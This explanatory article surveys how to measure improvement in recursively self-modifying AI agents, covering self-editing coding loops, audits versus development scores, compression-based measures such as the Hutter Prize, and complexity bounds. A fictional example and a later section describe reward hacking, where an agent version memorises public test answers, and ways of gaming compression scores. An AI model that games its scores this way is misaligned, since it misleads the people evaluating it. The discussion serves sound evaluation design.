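# Measuring progress and rationality in recursively self-modifying AI agents

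## Self-modifying agents and what counts as improvement

A self-modifying agent is a program that acts in an environment and can change its own code, memory or weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts). A recursive one uses each new version of itself to make the next. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, quotes Good alongside Marvin Minsky and John von Neumann, who published similar thoughts also in 1966, and reports that no working example yet existed. Since 2023 researchers have used large language models to build agents that edit their own source code. These agents often score better afterwards, so what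 a better score proves about them is now a practical question.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) describes an agent as a model's weights plus a scaffold, which is the software around the model (prompts, memory, tools, and the control logic that decides what runs when). A self-modifying agent can change either part. Retraining the weights is slow and expensive, while edits to the scaffold are quick and easy to undo. Most of the self-editing coding agents of 2025 and 2026 do not change the weights.

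Ren and colleagues count a change as self-improvement only if it lasts, which excludes working notes that vanish at the end of a task. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent that criticises and revises its own answer improves only the answer, unless the revision also changes something reusable, such as the agent's weights or tools.

### The loop

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent whose loop is easy to follow through one full turn. The run starts from a single simple agent, a language model with one tool for running shell commands and another for editing files. After that:

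1. The surrounding program picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions. High scorers have better odds, versions that already have many children have worse odds, and no version's chance falls to zero.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at benchmark tasks and writes a description of one feature to add.
3. The parent receives that description as if it were any other programming job, and implements the feature in its own code. The result is a child.
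4. The child attempts tasks from a coding benchmark, a fixed set of problems with automatic tests. It starts with ten, to check that it can edit code at all, and stronger candidates go on to more.
5. If the child compiles and can still edit a codebase, it enters the archive and may become a parent itself. Otherwise the program discards it.

Step 5 keeps a child even if its score is mediocre. The score sets the child's odds of being selected at step 1 of later rounds. Zhang and colleagues chose this design because a mediocre version sometimes leads to a good one.

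Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, use a simpler rule in their system AIDE². The system grades each rewrite by its average result on a set of research tasks, each with a fixed budget, and replaces the current version only if the rewrite's grade is higher. The agent under test sees a different score while it works, and its grade is calculated from data it never sees.

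A loop's development score is the score it uses to decide which changes to keep. An audit is an evaluation whose tasks and grader played no part in choosing those changes. A score on hidden data is still a development score if it is used to choose changes. In AIDE², the grade comes from hidden data but was also used to pick the winners, so their grades may partly reflect luck. Srikanth and colleagues accept this and retest the surviving agents on benchmarks that had no influence on the run.

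Scoring doesn't have to involve tasks, and a person can do it. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, modified its own rules of thumb, and according to Ren and colleagues its success depended heavily on the user, who read the output and removed unproductive rules. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent system named ELITE, which proposes several changes, implements each one in a separate copy of the same parent, compares the resulting code, and writes a single descendant that combines the compatible changes. Fixed scripts then check that the descendant compiles, imports its modules and handles tool calls properly. If it fails, ELITE keeps the parent. No task result enters any of these decisions, so the benchmark scores that the team measured afterwards are much closer to an audit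 than a development score could be. Some filter is still necessary, because performance collapsed when the team removed the validity checks on the candidate changes.

### Solver and improver

Two different jobs are going on in the loop. The solver is the part of the agent that does the tasks. The improver is the part that proposes changes to the agent, including, in a recursive agent, changes to itself. (Liu and colleagues use "Improver" more broadly, for whatever proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. The narrower sense is more convenient here because evaluation and selection are usually fixed code that people wrote.)

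In the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), one coding agent is both solver and improver. The paper explicitly assumes that an agent better at coding tasks is also better at editing itself. This is plausible when the tasks are coding tasks, but *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the benchmark were poetry writing, a better poet would not necessarily be better at modifying its own code. It also notes that the 2025 system produced its descriptions of what to change through a hand-written procedure that the agent could not modify. The *Hyperagents* system puts a "task agent" (the solver) and a "meta agent" (the improver) in one editable program, so the improver can rewrite itself. Even there, the main experiments keep parent selection and evaluation fixed.

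The word "improver" comes from an earlier system, which Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, set out more formally. A task there consists of a starting solution $s$ and a utility function $u$. A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number saying how good it is; here the outcomes are solutions, and $u(s)$ might be the accuracy of a piece of code on test data. An improver $I$ is a program that takes the task and a language model $L$ and returns a new solution,

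$$s' = I(u, s, L),$$

ideally with $u(s')$ much higher than $u(s)$. An improver is a piece of code too, so it can serve as the solution that needs improving. All this takes is a utility function for improvers, and STOP uses the average utility of the solutions that an improver produces over a set $D$ of training tasks:

$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(u,s) \in D} u(I(u, s, L)).$$

Each round then runs the current improver on its own code, $I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L)$. However, $\hat{u}$ scores an improver by how well it improves solutions to ordinary tasks, while in the next round it must be good at improving an improver. Zelikman and colleagues give this mismatch as one reason why a run need not get better at every step.

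Skill at solving tasks and skill at self-improvement can also differ in coding, where the assumption that they go together had looked safest. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent with a high benchmark score can have unproductive descendants, while a lower-scoring agent's descendants eventually do better. How well an agent solves tasks is therefore at best indirect evidence of how well it can improve itself.

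### Self-improvement and recursive self-improvement

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, distinguishes three levels of self-modification. Plain self-modification need not improve the program. Some computer viruses, for example, rewrite their own code only to look different to detection software. Self-improvement makes the program better at something. In recursive self-improvement, the program also "gets better at getting better".

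A program does not reach the highest level just by being applied to itself. Yampolskiy's example is a program that optimises other programs for speed. When someone runs it on its own source code, the first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, but after a few more the gain is zero. Adding hardware is not enough either, because extra memory improves almost any system without making it better at improving itself, although designing a faster kind of memory would count.

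*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) turns the idea into a criterion that one could in principle check. Its unit is work, roughly the number of computing steps. A round of improvement shows positive recursive gain if it meets two conditions. First, the old version must have helped to produce the new one, so that altering some part of the old version would have changed the outcome. Second, the new version must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work than the old one needed, or a larger improvement with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains generation after generation. The word "comparable" matters because reaching a fixed level of performance can become easier without the next step of the same size becoming easier.

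Many authors use the term more loosely. Srikanth and colleagues apply it to a loop in which each accepted rewrite becomes the code that the next round edits. In their main run, a separate agent developed by human engineers does all the editing, so the loop changes the solver but not the improver. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies the term more broadly, to AI that speeds up AI research and development, producing better AI that speeds up the research further. That process can involve whole laboratories and chip factories. A single agent that edits itself is a much narrower case and is easier to measure, because an experimenter can hold the people, the budget and the tasks fixed.

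### Capability and rationality

Capability is how well an agent does on a stated set of tasks with stated resources. Rationality is how close an agent's choices, including choices about rewriting itself, come to the best ones by a stated utility function, given the agent's information and resources. When outcomes are uncertain, the best choice is usually taken to be the one with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design, accepts only rewrites that it can prove will raise its expected utility.

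A self-modifying agent can become more capable by making an irrational decision. Suppose that an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks, and its utility function is the number of tasks solved. It considers a rewrite that has a 10% chance of raising the number to 60 and a 90% chance of breaking the program, so that it solves none. The expected utility of accepting is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 0 = 6, compared with 50 for keeping the current program. If the agent accepts anyway and the rewrite happens to work, it solves ten more tasks, even though accepting was a terrible choice given the odds.

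In theory, an agent may also accept a rewrite that damages it. Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* cites the "Simpleton Gambit" of Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, in which an agent does this because the reward on offer is high enough. Whether this is irrational depends on the utility function. If the function counts only reward, and the reward on offer outweighs all the future reward the agent loses through the damage, then accepting is the best choice despite the loss of capability. If the function counts tasks solved, the same choice is a mistake. Measuring an agent's rationality therefore requires first specifying the utility function, just as measuring capability requires specifying the tasks and the resources.

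### Why "better" is not one quantity

In the same paper, Yampolskiy lists ways a program can improve: it can solve the same problems faster, use less memory, make fewer errors, or find answers closer to the optimum. These measures work well enough for a program with one job, although even there they can conflict, since a program often gains speed by storing more. Improvement is harder to judge in a general-purpose program, because a gain in one area may come with a loss in another. He gives the example of two programs, one better at chess and the other at poker. Averaging each program's scores would rank them, but someone has to choose how much weight each game gets, and with programs this evenly matched, that choice decides the ranking.

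Yampolskiy concludes that "No change is strictly an improvement", and that every change trades a gain in some areas for a loss in others. That seems too strong, since removing a redundant calculation can save time without making anything else worse. The milder claim that most interesting changes involve a trade-off is hard to dispute, and it holds even within one game. Sunehag notes that one chess engine may play better than another when both have little computation per move, but worse when both have a lot. By his definition, one system dominates another only if it can match every level of performance the other can reach while doing no more work, so in many pairs neither system will dominate.

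One way to avoid choosing between chess and poker is to look for a measure that doesn't depend on any list of tasks. The best-known candidate is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given string. A million zeros have a very low Kolmogorov complexity, since a one-line program prints them. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. A compression program gives only an upper limit, since a better one might find something shorter. The measure also ignores how many steps the shortest program takes to run, which may be enormous.

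### Four versions of one program

A small fictional example compares these quantities. V0 is an agent that compresses text and solves tasks, and V1, V2 and V3 are alternative rewrites of it. The text is a 1,000,000-byte file that is new to all four versions. Plain storage takes 8 bits per byte, so 2.0 bits per byte means that the encoded file is a quarter of its original size. The improvement loop uses the public tasks for its development score, and the fresh tasks serve as an audit.

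| Version | What the rewrite did | Program size (bytes) | Bits per byte on the fresh text | Seconds per task | Public tasks solved (of 100) | Fresh tasks solved (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | Starting version | 100,000 | 2.0 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| V1 | Same outputs as V0, faster | 100,000 | 2.0 | 2 | 50 | 50 |
| V2 | Larger and slower program, better results | 150,000 | 1.5 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
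| V3 | Memorised answers to public tasks | 120,000 | 2.0 | 10 | 90 | 50 |

A loop that keeps the version with the highest public score would keep V3. That looks like reward hacking, which means raising a measurable score without a matching gain in what it stands for, although a customer whose questions all came from the public set would be well served by V3. V1 gives only answers that V0 could already give, but in a fifth of the time. V2 solves ten more tasks of each kind but takes four times as long per task. Someone who pays by the second and someone who pays by the solved task have different utility functions, and may well rank V1 and V2 in opposite orders. All of these columns describe how each version solves tasks, and none measures how well an agent starting from V1, V2 or V3 would write its own successor.

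## Compression as a measure of progress

A compression score uses the size of a compressed file to measure how well a program predicts data. It requires no list of tasks and no judge. This makes it attractive for tracking a self-modifying agent, since every new version can compress the same text and a script can compare the byte counts.

### From predictions to bytes

Suppose that a program reads a text one symbol at a time and, before each symbol, assigns a probability to everything that could come next. If the symbol that does come had probability $p$, an ideal code spends $-\log_2 p$ bits on it. A probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit. A probability of 1/256 costs 8 bits, the same as plain storage of a byte, and a probability of 0.99 costs only about 0.014 bits. The whole text $x_1, \dots, x_T$ then takes

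$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}) \text{ bits.}$$

Arithmetic coding is the standard way to compress a file to this length. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and cuts it into slices, one for each possible symbol, each as wide as that symbol's probability. It keeps the slice for the symbol that occurs, cuts that slice in the same way for the next symbol, and so on. If "q" had probability 1/4 and the "u" after it had 1/2, the remaining slice is 1/8 wide, and it takes about 3 bits to write down a number inside it. The decompressor runs the same predictor, makes the same cuts, and reads off the symbols from the number. For long texts, the result is within a couple of bits of $L$.

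Conversely, a code that uses $n$ bits for a symbol implicitly assigns it a probability of $2^{-n}$. As Greene (2026) notes in *Compression and Intelligence*, the loss that developers minimise when pretraining a language model is $L$ divided by $T$. Pretraining therefore teaches a model to compress text, although the loss does not include the model's size.

### Program plus encoded data

A compression score that leaves out the decompressor's size is easy to cheat. In *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, Mahoney (2006) describes a decompressor that contains a copy of the test file, so the compressed file can be empty. The remedy is to add the decompressor's size to that of the compressed file. Statisticians call minimizing this sum the minimum description length principle. The sum is an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of the data.

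Here is the total for the four fictional versions, on their 1,000,000-byte text:

| Version | Program (bytes) | Encoded text (bytes) | Total (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V0, starting version | 100,000 | 250,000 | 350,000 |
| V1, faster | 100,000 | 250,000 | 350,000 |
| V2, larger and better | 150,000 | 187,500 | 337,500 |
| V3, memorised answers | 120,000 | 250,000 | 370,000 |

V2 scores best because its extra 50,000 bytes of program shorten the encoded text by 62,500 bytes. V1 is five times as fast as V0 but ties with it, because neither term includes running time. Leonid Levin's variant of Kolmogorov complexity, which adds the logarithm of the running time, would distinguish them. V3 comes last only because its memorised answers count as part of the program. On encoded text alone, it would also tie with V0.

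V2's lead also depends on the length of the text. V2 saves half a bit per byte, so it makes up for its larger program only after 800,000 bytes. On a 500,000-byte text of the same kind, V0 would total 225,000 bytes and V2 243,750, so V0 would rank ahead. The program term only accounts for what a version brings along. Whether the complexity of an agent's own code indicates improvement is a different question.

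### Mahoney's case for text

Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist who works on data compression, argued in 2006 that compressing text well enough would amount to artificial intelligence. To compress text, a program needs a probability $P(s)$ for any string $s$. It must rate "recognize speech" as likelier than the similar-sounding "reckon eyes peach", which takes some knowledge of language and the world. Now suppose a machine could compute these probabilities exactly as they occur in human conversation. Given a question $q$, it could work out the probability of every answer $a$ as

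$$P(a \mid q) = \frac{P(qa)}{P(q)}$$

and draw its reply from that distribution. Its replies would follow the same pattern as a person's, so a judge could not tell the two apart, and the machine would pass Turing's test.

Mahoney argues that people can be intelligent and still be very bad at compressing files, because they already do the hard part, which is judging what is likely, but can't reproduce exact probabilities. The compressor and decompressor must use exactly the same probabilities, which is impossible for two brains but trivial for two copies of a deterministic program.

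Mahoney also offers a target for compression. Claude Shannon estimated that simplified English contains between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per character, based on experiments where people guessed the next letter of a text. Mahoney's own estimate is about 1 bit, plus roughly 0.25 for capitals and punctuation.

Mahoney's argument has held up in one respect. He called it an open question whether a program could learn language from unlabelled text alone, and today's language models get most of their fluency that way. But the argument is about a perfect predictor, so it doesn't imply that an imperfect one is any better at answering questions because it makes files 1% smaller. Mahoney's test file also contains formatting tags, links and user IDs, so a program can compress the file further without predicting the prose any better.

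### The Hutter Prize

The AI researcher Marcus Hutter funds a contest built on this idea. Its test file, enwik9, is the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. The Hutter Prize rules work as follows:

- The score is the size of the zipped compressor plus the size of a self-extracting archive. The archive must reproduce enwik9 exactly, with no network access or other outside input.
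- Each program may use at most 10 GB of memory and 100 GB of disk, and no graphics processor (GPU).
- Each program must finish within 70,000/$T$ hours, where $T$ is the machine's score on a standard speed test. On a laptop with $T$ = 1,427, that is 49 hours.
- A new record must be at least 1% smaller than the old one. It earns the same percentage of €500,000.

Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set the current Hutter Prize record in September 2024 with a program named *fx2-cmix*. The compressor takes 441,463 bytes and the archive 110,351,665, for a total of 110,793,128 bytes, or about 0.89 bits per byte. According to the prize's page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, this was a 1.59% improvement and earned €7,950. The next winner must get below 109,685,197 bytes.

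The best result in 2019, before the contest moved to this file, was 116,673,681 bytes, so the record fell by only 5% in five years. Language models improved greatly over the same period, mostly on hardware that the rules exclude. The prize therefore measures what programs can do on an ordinary computer in about two days, which is reasonable to measure but quite different from the state of AI.

The same file looks different without the limits. Mahoney runs an open ranking of compressors, and his *Rules for the Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2006) allow any amount of time, memory and disk. As of March 2026, Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* had two programs ahead of fx2-cmix: nncp, at 107,261,318 bytes, and cmix, at 108,244,767. Compressing the file with cmix took 173 hours and 31 GB of memory, well over both of the prize's limits. (The ranking also gives fx2-cmix a slightly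 better score than the prize does, since it leaves out the compressor and counts only the archive.)

*tufazip* (He, 2026) describes the neural compressor that took second place on this ranking in September 2026. Its network has 163 million weights and keeps learning while it compresses. The network adjusts its weights after each stretch of text, and the decompressor repeats exactly the same learning from the same starting point, so the final weights never have to be stored. At 16 bits each they would take about 326 MB, three times the size of the finished archive, which is 105,388,353 bytes including the decoder. The score for such a network adds up all its prediction errors during compression, so it measures how quickly the network learned as well as how good it became. This makes it a natural score for an agent that changes its own weights.

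Downing (2026) reports in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* that tufazip needs two Nvidia B200 GPUs and about a week to compress or decompress the file. By November, a dozen hybrid compressors, which don't rely on a neural network alone, had beaten it.

Speed matters indirectly under a time limit. *cmix-obias*, a later Hutter Prize submission descended from fx2-cmix, includes 15 optimisations that make the program 76% faster, which, according to its description, leaves time for a larger neural component. V1's speed-up could also save bytes if a later rewrite used the extra time to make better predictions.

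### Paying for the fall in code length

The level of a compression score shows how good an agent is at predicting, and a weak agent that learns fast will look bad on it. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, proposed rewarding the change instead. Let $L$ be the bits needed to describe the agent's model plus the bits needed to encode all its data so far with that model. Compression progress is then

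$$\Delta = L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}.$$

Schmidhuber wanted a form of curiosity that doesn't get stuck. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) explain that the more obvious approach, rewarding an agent for finding things it predicts badly, would leave it watching television static forever, because static is always surprising.

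Compression progress avoids this. A sequence of 1,000 fair coin flips takes 1,000 bits to encode, because the best possible prediction gives each outcome probability 1/2. However long the agent studies the flips, it cannot expect to predict new ones any better. It could memorise these flips and encode them in zero bits, but its model would then grow by about 1,000 bits, and $\Delta$ would still be zero. Data that the agent already predicts perfectly also yields no progress. But if a sequence first took 1,000 bits to encode and the agent then found an 80-bit formula that produces it, $\Delta$ would be 920 bits.

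The fictional agent gains 12,500 bytes by going from V0 to V2, gains nothing by going to V1, and loses 20,000 by going to V3. An expert agent that stays at 300,000 bytes also gains nothing, although it compresses better than any of these versions.

A poor starting version can inflate a reward for compression progress. If V0 had contained 50,000 bytes of useless code, deleting them would count as 50,000 bytes of progress, even though the agent would have learned nothing about the text. Penalizing increases in length as well as rewarding decreases helps, because the total reward then equals the first length minus the last, and the agent gains nothing by adding padding during the run and removing it later. The agent would still be rewarded for removing padding from the starting version, so an experimenter who reports compression progress should also report the starting length.

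### Can past progress predict more?

A practical drawback of compression progress is that the agent learns how valuable a piece of data was only after doing the computation. Herrmann and Schmidhuber ask whether past compression progress can predict future progress.

The starting point is $K^r(x)$, the length of the shortest program that outputs the string $x$ within $r$ steps. As $r$ grows, this length can fall but never rise. Each drop marks a shorter program that needs $r$ steps to output $x$. Given the curve up to some value of $r$, the question is whether it will drop again.

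Their proofs put effort on an abstract scale measured in bits. If the last drop came at $\hat m$ and the observation stops at $t$, the probability of a further drop is

$$2^{-(t-\hat m) + O(\log \hat n)},$$

where $\hat n$ is the length of the string. Apart from the logarithmic correction, each additional bit of stagnation halves the chance of another drop. The expected size of the remaining progress shrinks in the same way. The number and size of the earlier drops hardly matter, whereas existing curiosity methods often look mainly at how large the latest gain was.

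The result depends on a prior, meaning an assumption about how likely each string is to occur. The formula holds under the Length Prior, which assumes that strings come from random typing. It also holds under the Algorithmic Prior, which assumes that they come from randomly typed programs, when much of the description remains to be explored. If the current description is 100 bits longer than the point reached on the effort scale, a further drop is about 99 times as likely under the Algorithmic Prior as under the Length Prior, and the expected progress is about 2,500 times as large. Under the Speed Prior, which penalises long running times, the expected further progress is roughly zero.

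These proofs describe an extreme regime. Converting bits of effort into running time requires the Busy Beaver function, which gives the largest number of steps a halting program of a given length can take. It grows so fast that most of these times are physically impossible. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore also ran every program up to a fixed size in three very simple but universal computing systems, for up to 100,000 steps each. The largest run covered about 2.3 billion programs. As in the proofs, the longer it had been since the last progress, the less progress remained. Results under the Speed Prior were less pessimistic than in theory.

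This gives an agent choosing what to study next a reason to prefer data on which it made progress recently. An agent whose score has stalled may still have more to find. The proofs are about the best program for each amount of computation, but a real agent may be searching badly, and a better improver could then restart the progress. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also suspect that richly structured subjects such as weather and biology behave differently, with a long history of discoveries making further ones more likely.

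### Asking language models for short programs

Two recent tests apply the idea to language models by asking for a short program or formula that reproduces a sequence. *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) includes an example sequence of 74 bytes, or 592 bits, built from a few overlapping counting patterns. The common compression program gzip cannot shrink it. Arithmetic coding with a language model's predictions reduces it to 416 bits, and a program that specifies the patterns (such as counting from 110 in steps of 3) takes 320 bits.

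The test uses audio, Wikipedia text, human DNA and synthetic sequences generated by random short programs. It measures how often the model's program outputs the exact sequence, and how large the correct programs are compared with gzip's output for the same data. On 128-byte pieces of real data, GPT-4o's programs were correct between 36% and 84% of the time, depending on the type of data. Llama 3.1 405B's were correct only 6.5% of the time on text. In every category, the correct programs were on average larger than gzip's output. Yoran and colleagues read a sample of the correct programs for real data and found that more than 95% merely repeated the input in some roundabout way.

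They also trained small models on a million synthetic examples. The best of these solved 92.5% of new synthetic sequences, with programs little more than half the size of gzip's output, but it solved 0.1% or less on real data. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, so their scores don't show how well current models would do. The gap between synthetic and real data is the more lasting finding, because an agent that used the synthetic score as its development score would have appeared to make enormous progress while still failing on almost all real data.

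Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026), in *SuperARC*, ask for a formula that reproduces a short sequence, and they score 100 binary sequences. They sort the correct answers into three kinds. A "print" just copies the sequence, an "ordinal" answer lists the positions of the 1s, and everything else counts as a real attempt at a rule. The score is

$$\varphi = \delta_1\rho_1 + \frac{\delta_2\rho_2}{10} + \frac{\delta_3\rho_3}{100},$$

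where $\rho_1$, $\rho_2$ and $\rho_3$ are the shares of real rules, ordinal answers and prints, and each $\delta$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that rises with how much the answers compress.

The best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.042 out of 1. The test's own method for estimating complexity scored 1.000, but that result is nearly circular because the $\delta$ factors come from the same method.

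The language models' scores depend more on the weights of 1, 1/10 and 1/100 than on compression. A plain copy gets a $\delta$ of 0.76, and anything lower means that the formula is more complex than the sequence it reproduces. GPT-4.5 gave only ordinal answers, with a $\delta$ of 0.42, so it compressed worse than the models that just copied, but it still scored about five times as high. Claude 3.7 reproduced 81% of the sequences and Claude 3.5 only 20%, yet both scored 0.033 because Claude 3.5 found real rules for 6% of them. Their equal scores reflect a judgement made in choosing the weights. Scores also rose when the team added sequences of ordinary integers, and the team attributes this to models recalling familiar sequences from training.

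### Agents that build compressors

In Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* (2026), the agent being tested writes the compressor, which brings the measure closer to self-improvement. One of the index's four AI research tasks is to compress enwik8, the first 100 million bytes of enwik9. The agent gets 24 hours, one H100 GPU, eight processor cores and no internet. Vals AI then reruns the result in a clean environment, checks that it restores every byte, and counts both the archive and any software it needs to run toward the compressed size.

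A logarithmic scale converts the size into a score between 0 and 1, using three fixed points:

- 2.92 bits per byte, the baseline, scores 0. Gzip gets about this on the same file.
- 1.2435 bits per byte, the reference, scores 0.5. It is the result of nncp, with its decompressor included.
- 0.6 bits per byte, which Vals AI gives as the theoretical best, scores 1.

By October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best result, 1.2505 bits per byte, for a score of 0.50. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 1.3120 and Gemini 4 Argon 1.3476. Although they had a GPU, the leading agents mostly chose context mixing, an older technique that blends the predictions of many small models and adjusts the blend as it goes.

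Getting from gzip's level to within 1% of nncp in a day is impressive, but a score of 0.50 doesn't mean parity with the best human work. Alexander Rhatushnyak won a Hutter Prize in 2017 with about 1.22 bits per byte on this file, using around 1 GB of memory and no GPU. The top of the scale is even less certain, because nobody knows the Kolmogorov complexity of enwik8. The figure of 0.6 bits per byte is an assumption that happens to match the bottom of Shannon's range, and a different assumption would change the value of every gain beyond the reference.

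Bits per byte also depend on the length of the file. GPT-6 Astra's compressor scored 1.392 on enwik8 and 1.134 on the full enwik9, at least partly because a program that learns as it reads can learn more from a longer text. The agent in this task also improves a compressor, not itself, and each result comes from a single run. The score is evidence about the agent's skill at one kind of research, which a self-improving agent would need, but it doesn't show that the agent could apply that skill to its own code.

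### "Cannot be gamed"

Yoran and colleagues list as a benefit of their test that the compression metric "cannot be gamed", which is true in a narrow sense. The output either matches the original in every byte or it doesn't, so there is no grader to flatter, and weak tests can't let a wrong program through. Few other measures of progress have these advantages. But the check only shows that the program restores this data, and a score can still rise without the improvement people want.

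Someone still has to choose the data for a compression test, just as someone has to choose between chess and poker when testing an agent on games. In *Comparing Text Compression Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Haddadi and Teahan (2026) found that a language model compressed unstructured English data less effectively than plain English, by more than a factor of two at worst, while traditional methods performed much the same on different kinds of data. If an agent rewrites itself to rely on a language model, the rewrite will therefore look better on a mostly plain-English corpus than on a mixed one.

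An agent can also improve its compression score by moving information or computation to where the score doesn't count it. The KoLMogorov Test doesn't count the size of the language model or of Python's standard library, or running time up to a limit of five seconds. Tacconelli (2026) reports that Nacrith, a compressor built on a small language model, compresses enwik8 to 0.9389 bits per byte, far below anything in the Vals results. But enwik8 is a 100 MB file and Nacrith needs about 500 MB of model weights, which bring the total to about 41 bits per byte, about five times the uncompressed size. One copy of the weights can serve any number of files, however, and over 100 GB of text they would add only 0.04 bits per byte. Which figure matters depends on what the compressor is for.

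Finally, programs can be tuned to a fixed file. The Hutter Prize explicitly allows programs that fail on every input except enwik9, and fx2-cmix exploits the known file by applying a Wikipedia-specific transform and reordering the articles. The agents in the Vals task could study enwik8 for the whole 24 hours. Because the program's size counts towards the total, memorising the whole file doesn't help, but a trick that adds 1,000 bytes to the program and saves 100,000 does, even if it would save nothing on any other text.

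Mahoney acknowledged in 2006 that only secret data would prevent this, but chose a public file so that anyone could check the results. An experimenter testing a self-modifying agent doesn't have to choose, because they can use a public file for the development score and, after the last change, audit the final version on text that did not exist while the agent was working. Tacconelli tested Nacrith in a similar way, on a document published after its language model's training data ended. Nacrith compressed the document to 0.723 bits per byte, so memorised text does not explain its results.

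### Predicting is not acting

A more basic objection is that an agent could predict everything without accomplishing anything. Compression also counts all bits equally, although some matter more to decisions than others. Suppose that a million-byte report takes 2,000,000 bits to encode, and that an important decision depends on one yes-or-no answer in it. If an agent raises its probability for the right answer from 0.5 to 0.99, it saves only about one bit, so its compression score barely changes. Better predictions of the report's standard headings could save thousands of bits without changing any decision.

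The usual reply rests on a theorem Hutter proved in 2000. In the theorem's setting, an agent exchanges messages with an unknown environment that some computer program could simulate, and tries to collect as much reward as possible. In Mahoney's summary, the agent does best by assuming that the environment runs on the shortest program consistent with everything observed so far. Finding that program is the same problem as compressing the agent's experience as far as possible, so the ideal agent would also be an ideal compressor.

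This is a good reason to expect prediction to matter for action, but it supports a weaker claim than Mahoney's heading, "Compression is Equivalent to General Intelligence". The theorem is about the agent's own history of actions and observations, and a compressor tuned to Wikipedia may be useless for predicting that. Hutter's ideal agent also searches for the action with the highest expected reward, which no compressor does. Two agents with the same excellent predictor would get identical compression scores on any text, even if one always took the best available action and the other always took the worst.

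## Whether improvement can be read off the program or proved

There are two ways to judge a new version of an agent without testing it. One is to measure how much information its code contains, and the other is to prove that the new version is better. Both have led to theorems about self-improvement, which people often take to rule out more than they do.

### Mahoney's model

In June 2008 Mahoney, who runs the compression ranking, asked SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, whether anyone had a model of recursive self-improvement (RSI). Mahoney (2008) explained in *Is there a model for RSI?* that the agents in such a model would have to work out for themselves how to improve, so random mutation followed by selection from outside would not count. By September he had drafted his own model.

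In the summary that Yampolskiy gives, a program $P$ receives a time limit $t$ as its input. $P(t)$ is the number it has output after $t$ steps, or 0 if it has not finished. A goal is a function $G$ that gives every output a score. The model then has three definitions:

- **Having a goal.** $P$ has goal $G$ at time $t$ if some longer limit gives a higher score and no longer limit gives a lower one. In symbols, $G(P(t')) > G(P(t))$ for some $t' > t$, and $G(P(t')) \geq G(P(t))$ for all $t' > t$.
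- **Improving on a program.** $Q$ improves on $P$ if both have goal $G$ and $Q$ scores higher than $P$ under the same time limits. Yampolskiy's printed version of this condition has lost its quantifiers (the "for all" and "for some"), so it does not settle whether $Q$ must be ahead at every limit or only at some.
- **Recursive self-improvement.** $P_1$ is recursively self-improving if each version outputs the code of the next when it receives the special input −1, so that $P_i(-1) = P_{i+1}$ for all $i > 0$, and each version improves on the one before it, without end.

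A program that prints digits of π could fit these definitions. Let $G$ count the correct digits. The program has this goal because it prints more digits when it has more time. It would be recursively self-improving if the input −1 made it print the code of a faster π program, which could print a faster one still, and so on forever.

### The bound

Mahoney's bound depends only on the rule that each version outputs the next, so the missing quantifiers do not affect it. Anyone who has $P_1$ and the number $n$ can rebuild $P_n$: run $P_1$ on −1, run the resulting program on −1, and continue until $n-1$ runs are complete. The instructions for this loop have a fixed length, and writing down $n$ takes about $\log_2 n$ bits. If $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity, then

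$$K(P_n) \leq K(P_1) + O(\log n).$$

The millionth version's number takes only 20 bits to write, plus a few more to mark where it ends. That version's code might fill a whole disk, but its shortest description would still be barely longer than the first version's.

Mahoney originally made a stronger claim, that a machine cannot output a machine of greater complexity. Another list member, Peter de Blanc, refuted this with an example that McCabe (2008) quotes in a reply. De Blanc's machine prints a copy of itself with the model number increased by one, and each copy does the same. This sequence never ends, but only finitely many programs are no more complex than the first machine, so some copy must be more complex. The first such copy was printed by a less complex parent. The $\log n$ term allows for the complexity that the model number adds. The example also shows that complexity can rise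 without improvement, since no copy is better than its parent at anything.

### Complexity is not capability

Yampolskiy takes the bound to imply that very little gain in knowledge would be possible in practice. This would follow if a more capable program had to be more complex, but a simpler program can be more capable. A program that does long multiplication is shorter than one that stores a large multiplication table, and it also works on numbers outside the table. Adding random text to a program raises its complexity without improving it. McCabe similarly argues that a billion PCs are not much more complex than one PC but are far more useful.

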